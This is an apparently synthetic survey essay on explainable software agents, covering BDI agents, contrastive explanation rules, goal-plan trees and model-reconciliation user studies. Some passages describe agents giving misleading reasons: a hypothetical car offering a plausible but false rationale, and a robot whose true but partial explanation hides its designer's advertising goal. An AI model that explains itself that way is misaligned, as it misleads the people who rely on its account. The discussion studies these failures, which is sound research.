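# Whether software agents can give reasons that people understand, and how this is tested

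## What it means for a software agent to state a reason

An explainable agent is a computer program or robot that can tell people why it acted as it did. Research on the subject grew out of the medical advice programs of the 1970s and now covers robots, self-driving cars, game characters and programs built on language models. In a typical case, a military robot abandons a high-priority goal to pursue another, and its commander asks it to justify the change. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) describes this case and two milder ones, in which a self-driving car takes a turn unfamiliar to its passenger and a computer-controlled ally blocks a game player's path. The commander needs to understand the robot's answer, and to know whether it gives the real reason for the robot's choice and whether that reason was good enough.

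### Beliefs, desires and intentions

An *agent* is a program or robot that chooses actions over time in pursuit of goals. Its *attitudes* are the beliefs, desires, preferences and intentions that people ascribe to it. According to *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), people tend to ascribe intentions to the agents that act for them much as they do to other humans. In some agents, a programmer has encoded the attitudes as data, so the ascription refers to something definite. An agent programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions is a *BDI agent*. The model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of humans as planning agents.

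Agiollo and Omicini (2025) define belief, desire and intention in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*. A *belief* is something the agent takes to be true of the world, including the agent itself, and it may be incomplete or wrong. A *desire* is a state of the world that the agent aims to bring about, and an agent's desires may conflict. An *intention* is a goal or plan that the agent has committed to carrying out. Unlike desires, an agent's intentions must be consistent with each other.

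Explanations often need one more attitude, a *valuing*, which is a preference for one option over another, cited as a reason for a choice. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card, a colleague called Ann has decent coffee if she is in her office, and a shop sells good coffee at a price. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it fetched the card, it can cite a desire (to get kitchen coffee), beliefs (it has a card, and Ann is out) and a valuing (it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee, written getShopCoffee < getKitchenCoffee). The explanation includes the valuing because the agent could have gone to the shop but chose the kitchen. Ann's coffee was unavailable, so the belief that she is out is enough to explain why the agent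 didn't choose it.

A BDI agent repeats a cycle. Its sensors deliver new information, and a belief revision function reconciles this with its existing beliefs. The agent uses the revised beliefs and its current intentions to generate options, which are desires it might pursue. A filter keeps the options that seem achievable, and these become intentions. The agent then selects a plan for each intention and acts on it. In most implementations, a plan is a sequence of steps that a programmer wrote beforehand.

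Suppose the commander's robot works this way, and the goal it dropped was to watch a depot across a river. Its camera shows that the only bridge is down. It revises its belief about the route, the depot no longer passes the filter, and watching the road on the near side becomes the new intention. Each piece of information needed to answer the commander was at some point a separate entry in the program's memory. Many agents have no such entries. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) contrasts deliberative agents, which plan with a model of the world, with reactive agents, which respond to each situation one action at a time. Many reactive agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and receives rewards for success. Nobody has written a belief or a goal into these agents that software could look up.

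### Comprehensible, faithful and reasonable

A *stated reason* is the ground for acting that the agent gives, or that its software reports it had. The *listener* is the person who receives the explanation. A stated reason is *comprehensible* if the listener can understand and use it, *faithful* if it matches what produced the action, and *reasonable* if it would justify the action if it were true.

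A stated reason can easily have some of these properties without the others. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, describes a man who runs red lights and drives on the sidewalk to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and explains afterwards that he thought his friend's life was in danger. Suppose a self-driving car were carrying the same patient and ran the lights because its camera failed to detect them. If the car then gave the man's explanation, the listener would understand it and the danger would excuse the driving, but the danger would not be why the car ran the lights.

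The opposite failure occurred in a training game for US Army officers. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes a feature of the game that let players question the simulated soldiers. Early versions explained the behaviour of squads and smaller teams. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep players' attention on the larger platoons and partly because the answers faithfully described behaviour that was unreasonable by the standards of Army doctrine.

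In an early paper, *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) put faithfulness, which they called fidelity, first on their list of requirements. They argued that nobody should trust an explanation that misreports the system's reasoning. They ruled out text that a programmer writes in advance, because it may no longer fit the program after the program changes. Langley likewise holds that an agent must give a genuine account of why it acted, not a plausible story made up afterwards. He accepts that this excludes opaque behaviour learned from large training sets.

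He treats reasonableness separately, in terms of social norms. An agent has what he calls justified agency if it follows society's norms and explains its activities in those terms, including cases where one norm had to override another. He hypothesizes that an agent able both to explain itself and to follow norms would need no additional mechanisms to justify itself. He proposes testing this, for example in simulated city driving, and concedes that norms may differ from ordinary goals in ways that would make the hypothesis false.

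### The task of explainable agency

Langley and his co-authors had already specified in 2017 what an agent must do to explain itself. Their agent starts with complex objectives that require activity over time, and with background knowledge about the things and activities involved. It must record the decisions it makes while planning, acting and monitoring its progress, then produce a summary report in terms people can follow, and then give understandable answers to questions about particular choices. They have in mind a debriefing, in which a robot accounts for a mission after carrying out its instructions with little or no interaction. They expect this to be far harder than explaining single choices as they come up, as a recommender system does.

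Langley and colleagues require four abilities of such an agent:

- It can explain the decisions it made while planning: which alternatives it considered, what it expected of each, and why it chose as it did.
- It can report the actions it carried out, in more or less detail as the occasion demands, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans.
- It can explain how events diverged from the plan and how it adapted, give its reasons for adapting, propose what would have been better in hindsight, and discuss what it would have done in other situations.
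- It can put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar, whatever format it uses internally.

To answer the commander's question, an agent mostly needs to be able to explain why it departed from the plan. If it could only list its actions, it could confirm that it had left the high-priority goal but could not give its reason.

They conclude from these abilities that the agent's design must contain three elements. The first is content that supports explanation: terms for the objects and activities of the domain, structures for whole plans, and a notation for choices, the selections made and the criteria behind them. The second is an episodic memory, which stores the states, actions and values the agent considered, a trace of what it then did, and the anomalies that led it to revise the plan. They compare this memory to the "think-aloud" protocols that psychologists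 collect from people solving problems, except that the agent keeps the protocol for later use. The third is access to the memory, which requires the agent to interpret a question in at least restricted natural language, find the relevant part of the memory, and report it intelligibly.

An agent could meet all these requirements and still explain itself badly, so the paper also proposes ways to judge its explanations. People would rate how clear and suitable its answers are and how far they trust it. A more objective test would check whether people who have interacted with the agent can predict what it will do in future situations. Neither measure tests faithfulness directly. People may rate an invented story highly for clarity and trust. The prediction test is more likely to expose one, because a false reason will tend to mislead people about new cases, though not always. The paper reports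 no experiment, and its authors knew of no existing system that met all four requirements. Eight years later, *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* argued that researchers still neglected evaluation with people, and that those who did collect ratings often borrowed questionnaires without a grounding in survey design.

### Earlier systems that explained themselves

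The first programs to explain their conclusions were expert systems, which applied rules supplied by specialists. The best known is MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) cites a ranking of 15 desirable abilities for such systems, in which explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. Early systems explained their conclusions by replaying or paraphrasing the rules they had applied. These explanations were faithful, but *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) recounts the finding that users could not easily understand a system's reasoning from a paraphrase of it. The rules contained too much programming detail and too little about why anyone would reason that way. In a 1993 chapter on what they called second-generation expert systems, William Swartout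 and Johanna Moore proposed writing down the missing knowledge, including both the facts of the domain and the strategy for reasoning about them. Software would compile the working rules and draw its explanations from this fuller account. Barzilay and colleagues report that developers were slow to adopt this approach because it gave them extra work that did not help with the system's main job. A rival method left the expert system unchanged and built a separate chain from the data to the conclusion afterwards, which meant doing much of the reasoning twice.

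Agents that act over time needed a different method from rule traces. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, describes Debrief, a program attached to a simulated fighter pilot. Asked why the pilot began using its weapons, Debrief recalls the situation at that moment and reruns the decision with the simulated world disconnected. It then removes features of the situation one at a time, rerunning the decision each time. If the pilot's choice changes, the removed feature goes into the explanation. The weapons case took seven reruns. The method filters out the programming detail that had spoiled the rule traces, but it can miss a decision that depended on something being absent. Johnson tried it informally with US Naval Reserve pilots, who found the explanations very helpful for checking the agent. They often wanted to question its beliefs as well, so he added that facility.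 The Army game of van Lent and colleagues also worked from a log, but without rerunning decisions. It answered five fixed questions about a platoon's task, progress, organisation, numbers and ammunition. It could report that soldiers secure a building's perimeter before they assault it, but not why, because the task stored the order of steps without the reason for it. A 2003 Army evaluation of the game did not report on the explanations. Langley later objected that both systems carried out stored knowledge rather than plans they had made themselves, and that neither explained why one activity was preferable to another.

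### Four approaches and where they part

Later researchers have taken four approaches, which differ mainly in where the stated reason comes from.

One way for a software agent to state a reason is to report its own attitudes. Winikoff's software picks out the beliefs, desires and valuings behind an action from a goal-plan tree, a diagram of the agent's goals and the ways of reaching them. Part of the case for this is that, in studies, people explain their own choices in these terms. The explanation is also faithful, because it draws on the same structure that guides the action. The obvious drawback is that somebody has to program the agent with such a tree first.

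A second approach fits the account to the listener. Sado and colleagues give the example of a boy who opened a window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was. Both reasons may be true, and the one worth stating depends on what the listener already knows. Moore and Paris accordingly listed sensitivity to the user's knowledge and goals alongside fidelity. Supporters of full accounts and supporters of fitted ones disagree about how much a program can leave out without misleading the listener about why it acted.

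Other researchers infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. This requires no access to the program's internals, so it also works for reactive agents with no recorded goals. Johnson doubted that observing behaviour was enough, because behaviour depends on the agent's assessment of the situation and on goals that change from moment to moment. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, likewise observe that the decisions of BDI agents can be difficult to interpret from behaviour alone. Observers may also bring their own expectations. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people who had to name a game-playing agent's goal seemed to prefer believing that it wanted to survive, though the paper calls for more research on this.

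The newest approach lets a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, describe itself. Agiollo and Omicini point out that many agents built on such models already store their picture of the world as text, which can be treated as a set of beliefs even if the designers never called it that. People can read that text without knowing whether it produced the action. A defender of self-description could answer that an account is useful if it lets people predict what the agent will do, whether or not it reflects the process that produced the action. By Langley's standard, the account remains a rationalisation until someone shows that it reflects that process.

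## Agents that explain themselves by their beliefs, goals and preferences

Langley's demand for a genuine account of why an agent acted seems easiest to meet with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, because software can look up the beliefs and goals that the agent acted on. Supporters of this approach also expect people to understand the resulting explanations.

### Why people would understand such reasons

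*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, takes its vocabulary from the psychologist Bertram Malle's 2004 book on how people explain behaviour, *How the Mind Explains Behavior*. People use several types of concept to explain behaviour, and the type that best suits software explaining its decisions is what Malle calls a reason. He divides reasons into desires, beliefs and valuings. A valuing directly indicates a good or bad feeling about an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. Malle argues that valuings are distinct from both beliefs and goals.

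People also explain robots in these terms. Winikoff and colleagues cite de Graaf and Malle (2019), *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, as evidence. According to Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, that study used a fine-grained qualitative analysis of people's verbal explanations. It suggests that listeners will find talk of a robot's beliefs and desires familiar, but not that they take it literally. Datteri notes that few studies of human-robot interaction investigate whether people believe robots have minds. One possible reason is that researchers in the field don't find the question very important. Much of their work was inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who on one reading considered mental states a useful way to describe a system, whatever is inside it.

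A BDI agent has the beliefs and goals that people cite when they explain what they do, but it has no valuings unless somebody adds them, so Winikoff and colleagues extended the model with preferences over options. These preferences are narrower than Malle's valuings because they always rank one option above another, whereas a person can like snow without comparing it to anything.

This approach also saves work. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues contrasted two ways of building explanations. A developer can derive them directly from the agent's reasoning, which requires nothing beyond the agent, but their quality is uncertain. Or the developer can add knowledge purely for explaining, which allows finer tuning but requires more modelling. The researchers chose the first method and asked whether the history of an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions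 was enough for a useful explanation.

### Goal-plan trees

To pick reasons out of that history, software needs a description of how the agent's goals and actions fit together. A goal-plan tree provides this, with the agent's main goal at the top, the ways of reaching it branching out below, and the actions at the bottom. BDI programmers usually write plans, each with a triggering event, a condition for using it and a body of steps. The tree is a standard abstraction that covers many of the languages they use.

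Every node in the tree is either an action or a goal. An action can have preconditions, which must be true before the agent can do it, and postconditions, which it makes true. A goal has one or more children, and its type determines whether the agent must do all of them in any order (*all*), do all of them in sequence (*seq*), or choose one (*one*). Winikoff adds two special kinds of choice. In a *sone* node, the agent considers the options in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition is true. In an *xone* node, the conditions exclude each other, so only one option is ever open.

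The coffee example has this tree:

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (in sequence)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - Get own card, if the agent has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee from the kitchen machine
  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (in sequence)
    - Go to the office
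    - Get a pod
    - Get coffee from Ann's machine
  - Get shop coffee, if the agent has money (in sequence)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get coffee from the shop

### Fixed patterns

The earliest methods for BDI agents took a reason from a fixed position in the tree. Broekens and colleagues compared three, which used the nearest goal above the action, the belief that enabled the action, and the next goal or action. If someone asked the coffee agent why it got its own card, these methods would give "I wanted a staff card", "I had a card" and "I wanted to go to the kitchen". All three answers are true, but none explains why the agent was getting coffee from the kitchen when it could have gone to the shop.

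Broekens and colleagues tried the patterns on eleven actions of an agent that cooks pancakes, and no pattern was best for every kind of action. They provisionally recommended that an explanation give the parent goal by default and, for an action in a sequence, add the condition that enabled the action. For an action that starts a new phase, the explanation should give the parent goal and the condition that enabled that goal. Where the agent chooses between alternatives, the programmer should give the subgoal a meaningful content, because a listener learns very little from "I wanted to choose a method". The quality of the explanation therefore depends partly on the quality of the tree.

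Maaike Harbers, one of the group, proposed a pattern in her 2011 dissertation that combines the goal with the beliefs that enabled the chosen behaviour. An agent that got its coffee from Ann's office would explain, "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room." Winikoff objects that all of this work used fixed patterns when it needed a general algorithm, and that it wasn't connected to the evidence on how people explain themselves. The patterns also don't include valuings, so an agent using them can't explain that it rejected another option.

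### Which reasons enter the answer

Winikoff and colleagues' algorithm takes a goal tree, a trace of the actions the agent performed, and a question of the form "why did you do X?" If X isn't in the trace, the question makes no sense, and the algorithm returns a special symbol to indicate this. Otherwise it works down the tree and collects *explanatory factors*. It ignores any branch in which the agent did nothing before X, since such a branch couldn't have influenced whether the agent did X. Most of the algorithm deals with choice points, which the paper treats as central to explanation.

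Winikoff later restated the method as a set of rules. He writes a desire for goal N as D:N, a belief that C is true as B:C, and a preference for N2 over N1 as V:N1<N2. The full answer is the set of all factors that the following rules produce.

1. Desires are the goals above X in the tree, except for goals that only offer a choice. "I want to get coffee" tells the listener less than "I want to get kitchen coffee", so the rule keeps the more specific goal.
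2. The preconditions of X, and of every action before X, enter as beliefs, because the agent couldn't have reached X otherwise. The rule drops a precondition if an earlier step in a sequence brought it about. An agent getting coffee at the shop doesn't mention that it was at the shop, because it had just gone there.
3. The conditions attached to X and to the goals above it also enter as beliefs. They are what made this route available.
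4. At each *one* node above X, the rule adds the failed condition of every option that was closed. For a *sone* node it adds only the failed conditions of options earlier in the order. For an *xone* node it adds none, because the condition of the chosen option already implies that the others were false.
5. At each *one* node above X, every option that was open and that the agent didn't take produces a valuing: the agent preferred the option it took.

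Take the earlier case, in which Ann is out and the agent gets its own card to make coffee in the kitchen, and suppose that it also has money and that a colleague could lend a card. The question "why did you get your own card?" then has a six-factor answer (the sign ¬ means "not"):

| Factor | Why it enters the answer |
|---|---|
| D:getKitchenCoffee | It is the only goal above the action that isn't just a choice |
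| B:ownCard | The agent needed to have a card of its own |
| B:staffCardAvailable | This condition made the kitchen an option |
| B:¬AnnInOffice | Ann's absence closed the office option |
| V:getOthersCard<getOwnCard | A colleague's card was available too |
| V:getShopCoffee<getKitchenCoffee | The agent had money, so the shop was open |

The original version of the algorithm had two further kinds of factor. A *preparatory* factor explains that an action makes something true that a later action needs, as in "I went to the kitchen because I need to be there to get coffee". A *failure* factor reports an option that the agent tried without success. If the agent sets out for Ann's office and Ann leaves for a meeting before it arrives, the plan fails. The agent then goes back up the tree to the nearest choice and picks another option. If someone asks why it then went to the shop, it can answer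 that it had money, that it prefers good coffee to bad, and that it tried to get pod coffee and failed. The 2026 rules omit both kinds and use only desires, beliefs and valuings.

### Asking "instead of what?"

Six factors are a lot for a question about a staff card. When people ask why, they often have a particular alternative in mind but may not state it. A *contrastive question* has the form "why did you do X instead of F?", where F is the *foil*. In Winikoff's approach, the agent still explains X but leaves out anything that doesn't help explain why it didn't do F.

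The filter compares the positions of X and F in the tree. If a goal lies above both of them, it is as much a reason for F as for X, so the filter removes that goal and the conditions attached to it. The exception is the lowest node that X and F share. The agent chose between them there, so the filter keeps the closed options and valuings at that node. The filter also removes the preconditions of all actions before X. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, Winikoff argues that someone who asks about X presumably found nothing odd in what came before it.

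In the coffee example, someone might ask, "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" Both actions serve the goal of getting a staff card, which is part of getting kitchen coffee, which in turn is part of getting coffee. The explanation therefore leaves out the desire for kitchen coffee, the belief that a staff card was available, and everything about Ann and the shop. Two factors remain, the agent's belief that it had its own card (B:ownCard) and its preference for using that card over a colleague's (V:getOthersCard<getOwnCard).

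The filter removes far fewer factors when the foil is further away. If the foil is going to the shop, it shares only the top node with getting the card. Winikoff's definition then keeps all six factors, including Ann's absence and the agent's preference for its own card, though neither helps explain why the agent chose the kitchen over the shop. This is because the definition keeps every closed or rejected option at the relevant choices, whether or not that option leads to the foil.

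Often the listener doesn't state a foil. The software then finds every valid foil, computes the answer for each, and combines the answers, leaving out a factor only if every foil would remove it. Ideally a valid foil would be any action the agent could have done instead of X. Checking this would mean searching through possible runs of the agent, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. X and F must come from different options of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action of its option. In the coffee tree, the valid foils for getting one's own card are getting a colleague's card, going to the office and going to the shop. The answer for going to the shop includes all six factors, so the combined answer does too.

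A contrastive answer can also leave out the reason a listener most wants. One of Winikoff's examples is a search-and-rescue drone with a low battery that moves towards a charging station. The full explanation mentions the battery, but the contrastive explanation of why the drone moved rather than charged is that it was not yet at the station. The filter discards the low battery because it is equally a reason to charge. This answers someone who wondered why the drone wasn't already charging, but doesn't help someone who wondered why it had stopped searching.

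### How much shorter the answers are

The filter can only remove factors, so a contrastive answer cannot be longer than the full one. To measure how much shorter contrastive answers are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes, at most five levels, and at most five children per node. He based these settings on the pancake agent's tree, which has 22 nodes. For each action in each tree, his program created a run in which the agent performed that action, and set the conditions to match. It then counted the factors in the full answer and in the contrastive answer for every valid foil.

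The reduction was largest when the full answer was long. Once the full answer had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length however long the full one became. Contrastive answers were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for logistics.

These results concern only the number of factors. The conditions in the random trees had no meaning, so nobody could have judged whether the shorter answers were good. The test also supplied a foil every time, and the coffee example shows that the gain can disappear when the listener doesn't name one. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves, partly because his tests with people gave mixed results that a badly chosen foil might explain.

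### Whether the preferences are real

The argument that these explanations are faithful depends on the agent reporting what it used to decide. This is plausible for beliefs and desires, since the conditions in the tree are the ones the agent checks. It is more doubtful for valuings, because under the 2026 rules the software infers a preference instead of looking one up. If an option was open and the agent took a different one, the software concludes that the agent valued the one it took more. It would report a preference even if the agent had picked between open options at random. The *sone* node covers agents that choose by a fixed order, but only if whoever drew the tree labelled the choice correctly.

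For the 2021 algorithm, Winikoff and colleagues annotated each way of getting coffee with its quality, cost and distance, and specified which of these mattered most, so the software can explain why the agent preferred an option. An agent that chose the kitchen can explain that quality is its most important concern but that the kitchen was cheaper and closer than the shop. Winikoff says that developers can add the same annotations to the newer method. They should probably do so wherever faithfulness matters, because without the annotations a valuing is partly guessed from the agent's behaviour.

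### Whether the reasons are the designer's

A programmer wrote the coffee agent's options and ranked them, so the preferences it gives as reasons may be the programmer's. Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025) argue in *Who Am I Dealing With?* that explaining an agent's goals can hide its designer's goals. For example, a recommender system may explain that it suggested a product because the product resembles others the customer liked, while its designer wants the customer to spend more money. They compare this to misdirection, which deceives people by drawing their attention to the wrong place.

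Their own example is a robot that has to reach a flag by a safe and short path. Its designer wants the person guiding it to see advertisements, and so points the robot to the left and narrows one passage with boxes. The robot then recommends the path with the advertisements, explaining that it is too wide for the narrow gap and that its path is one of the shortest. The explanation is true but omits the designer's aim.

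The robot in this example is a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions from a model of the world, and its designer influences it only through its body and surroundings. According to the paper, the problem isn't confined to planners. It seems worse for BDI agents, whose programmers also write the goals and the options. Suppose the owner of the coffee shop had written the coffee agent and ranked shop coffee first. The agent would report this preference faithfully. If the owner had instead left Ann's office out of the tree, the agent couldn't explain why it didn't go there, because an action outside the tree is never a valid foil.

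A defender of the approach can reply that none of this makes the stated reason unfaithful. The robot did take that path because it was short and passable. People's preferences have causes too, and we don't usually say that a person who likes coffee because of an advertisement is lying about liking it. I think this reply is right about faithfulness, but it doesn't help a listener decide whether to follow the robot's advice. That depends on whether the reason is a good one for the listener, and the designer's aim matters to that question.

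Caglar and colleagues therefore add a second part to the explanation. The first part corrects the listener's picture of the robot until its plan looks like the best one. The second shows that every best plan in this environment also serves the designer's goal, and identifies a different arrangement the designer could have chosen in which this would not be true. For example, if the designer had turned the robot but not placed the boxes, the robot would have avoided the advertisements. Such an alternative doesn't always exist. The method also needs a hypothesis about the designer's goal as input, and the agent's own records may not contain one. Caglar and colleagues expect that designers will often prefer to hide their influence, so they intend the method for an outside tool that the user runs. On 20 standard planning problems, the usual kind of robot explanation took well under a second on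 average, and the combined explanation took between about 8 and 76 seconds.

The experiment to test the idea had 120 participants, split equally into three groups. One group received no explanation, one received the robot's explanation, and one received both the robot's and the designer's. In each of six scenarios, the robot recommended a path and the participant could accept it or choose another. Participants earned a fixed payment, so watching advertisements took up their time without earning them more. Those who learned the designer's goal avoided fewer advertisements, although knowing it should have helped them avoid more. When there were two paths, people who had only the robot's explanation took the path without advertisements 55.8% of the time, against 18.3% for those who also learned the designer's goal. With a third path that the robot couldn't get through, the figures were 35% and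 9.2%. The people who knew the designer's goal also trusted the robot and the designer more.

The participants' comments suggest a reason. Those who learned the designer's goal understood why the advertisements were there, while some in the robot-only group were confused that the robot kept choosing them. But several of the informed participants took the goal as an instruction, and one worried that by avoiding the advertisements "you might be failing the brief". The authors add that each advertisement took only a few seconds, which may have been too little to create a conflict between the participants' interests and the designer's. The experiment supports the claim that an agent's own explanation leaves people unaware of its designer's goal. It doesn't show that telling people the goal protects their interests, and a test in which the goal works seriously against those interests would be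 more informative.

### Explaining what the agent actually did

A goal-plan tree describes what an agent can do in general, but a particular run may be more complicated. For example, a cleaning robot checks one location after another with a plan that ends by calling itself, so it uses the same plan and performs the same actions many times. "Why did you pick up the garbage?" can have a different answer each time, and a tree that doesn't include times isn't enough to distinguish the occasions.

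In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues draw explanations from a record of the agent's run. Their system covers agents written in AgentSpeak(L), a logic-based language for BDI agents, and in Jason, a programming language based on it. At each step, the record contains the agent's beliefs, the plans it was using with their details filled in, and the step it performed. Each factor in an explanation has a time attached, for example that the agent wanted goal G at time 1 and believed C at time 2. A separate program receives this information while the agent runs and answers questions about it later, so the agent's own reasoning doesn't change. Agents can also ask each other "why" questions in a message that specifies the action, the time and, optionally, a foil (an alternative to compare with what happened).

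The rules resemble the earlier ones, but they include a valuing in the answer only if both plans were usable at that moment and the agent preferred one. Jason normally takes the first usable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. In that case the explanation gives the failed conditions of the earlier plans, and it reports a preference only if there is separate information about one. This removes most of the guesswork about preferences described above.

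In the paper's case study, someone asks the cleaning robot why it picked up garbage at time 2. The answer has eight factors, none of which is a valuing. Two are beliefs that there was no garbage at the robot's location at time 1 and that there was some at time 2. Five are goals, with names such as `carry_to`, `take` and `ensure_pick_rec`. The last is that the robot couldn't use the alternative plan, because that plan required there to be no garbage. This is probably as faithful as a BDI explanation gets, but it seems unlikely to please the robot's owner. The paper leaves open how an agent should present the factors to a person.

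The system is also at an early stage. For the case study, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues translated the robot's run by hand into the format their program reads, although they have software that records Jason agents automatically. The program ignores built-in operations whose effects nobody has described, handles only simple chains of inference between beliefs, and doesn't yet fully cover plans that start because a belief changed. The researchers argue that these gaps make explanations less detailed or add unneeded factors, but don't make them wrong. But an explanation can still mislead if it leaves out the important step.

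*A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) addresses readability. It also starts from the logs of Jason agents, but turns them into an implementation-level account for programmers, a design-level account for software designers and a domain-level account for ordinary users. Its example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner and refuses once the owner reaches a daily limit set by the Department of Health. The domain-level explanation is that the robot couldn't satisfy the request given the daily limit. The design-level explanation is that an intention had to manage a failure in the goal `has(owner,beer)` using the plan `too_much_beer`. The implementation-level explanation lists reasoning cycles, plan options and messages.

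The levels must be consistent with each other. Each event at a higher level must rest on at least one event at the level below. If one design-level event explains another, the log events behind the first must help explain the log events behind the second. This is a sensible way to simplify an account without making things up, but it depends on someone correctly specifying which events cause which. Yan and colleagues don't offer a general definition of causality, and they acknowledge that the quality of an explanation depends on how the causal links are defined.

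Their working prototype produces only the implementation and design levels, because the domain level needs knowledge of what the system is for, which the log doesn't contain. Their example shows why this matters. The implementation-level account of the refused beer ends with the robot removing the goal `has(owner,beer)` "because the goal is achieved", although the owner still has no beer. Presumably the plan for refusing had run to its end, and the software treats that as success.

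## Fitting the explanation to what the listener knows

When the cleaning robot gave eight factors for picking up garbage, its owner probably knew several of them already. Another group of researchers would start from what the owner knows. They hold that an action puzzles people because their picture of the agent or the world differs from the agent's own, so the explanation should correct that difference and can leave out everything else the agent considered. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) turned this view into a procedure that software can follow in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They criticize earlier planning programs for explaining themselves in a soliloquy, justifying each plan by the program's own model. Such an explanation helps experts who know that model, but most listeners are not familiar with it.

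### Model reconciliation

The procedure is for planners. A planner's model contains the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, including what each action requires, changes and costs. R is the robot's model, and H is the model that the listener is assumed to have. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The robot chooses a plan with the lowest cost in its own model, so C(π, R) = C\*(R). The listener is puzzled if C(π, H) > C\*(H), because a lower-cost plan seems to be available.

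The robot can respond by switching to a plan that makes sense in H, which is called *explicable* planning, but such a plan may be inefficient or even impossible. Alternatively, it can keep its plan and correct H, which is called *model reconciliation*. Each correction changes one item in H to match R. An explanation is *complete* if the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model.

Suppose a robot is searching a damaged building for a commander outside, who has only the old map. It has to reach the far room, and there are four possible routes:

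| Route | Commander's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| North corridor | 2 minutes | Rubble blocks it |
| South corridor | 3 minutes | Rubble blocks it |
| Through the east wall | Solid wall | The wall is down, but there is rubble behind it |
| Pump room | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

The robot goes through the pump room, and the commander wonders why it didn't take the north corridor. If the robot reports only the rubble in the north corridor, the south corridor still looks better on the commander's map. Reporting the rubble in both corridors makes the pump room the best route on that map. No single true correction would do this, so these two are the smallest complete explanation. The software finds this explanation by applying corrections to the commander's map and checking whether the robot's plan has become the best one.

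This explanation doesn't mention the east wall, because the commander believes it is solid. If the commander later learns that the wall is down, the gap will look like a four-minute route and the pump room will again seem a poor choice. A *monotonic* explanation prevents this by including enough corrections that the plan still looks best whatever else the listener learns about the robot's model. Here it would add the rubble behind the east wall. Reporting every difference between the two maps would also work, but could overload the commander if the building is badly damaged. Correcting only the commander's beliefs about the actions in the plan would not help, since the pump room is the same on both maps.

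Corrections can also concern what the robot can do. A Fetch robot, one of the paper's examples, has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block and drive off, and is puzzled when it tucks its arm first. The smallest correction is to tell them that the robot has to tuck its arm before it moves. The correction leaves out the torso because tucking the arm also lowers the torso on this robot.

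The method assumes the listener can work out the best plan as well as the software can. It also does not specify which explanation to give when several are equally short. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value formally equivalent corrections differently. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans. For systems that combine discrete choices with continuously changing quantities, optimal planning is undecidable, meaning no program can do it in every case.

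*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) allows for differences between the planner's model and the listener's, but leaves the listener's uncorrected. It turns the listener's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. If the commander asks why the robot didn't use the north corridor, the planner looks for a plan that does use it, and the commander can see the result. This seems better suited to listeners who want to test an alternative than to those who have a fact wrong.

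### Testing the corrections on people

The main user study is *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to an earlier paper with the same main title. It consisted of two experiments using a mock search-and-rescue task.

In the first experiment, participants explained 12 plans to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on it. Twelve participants had to show that each plan was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten had to do the same with as little information as possible, and mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. Participants were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the plan's cost with the cost of other routes. Because the instructions told everyone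 to correct the map, the experiment can't show that people would choose this kind of explanation unprompted.

In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander. On each of 12 maps, the robot proposed a route and the participant judged whether it was the best one or merely one that worked. Participants earned 50 points for a correct judgment, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked for explanations judged correctly in the great majority of cases. On some maps, the explanation showed only that the route would work, not that it was the best. Participants generally got these right too, which suggests that they were using the corrections and not simply trusting the robot. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

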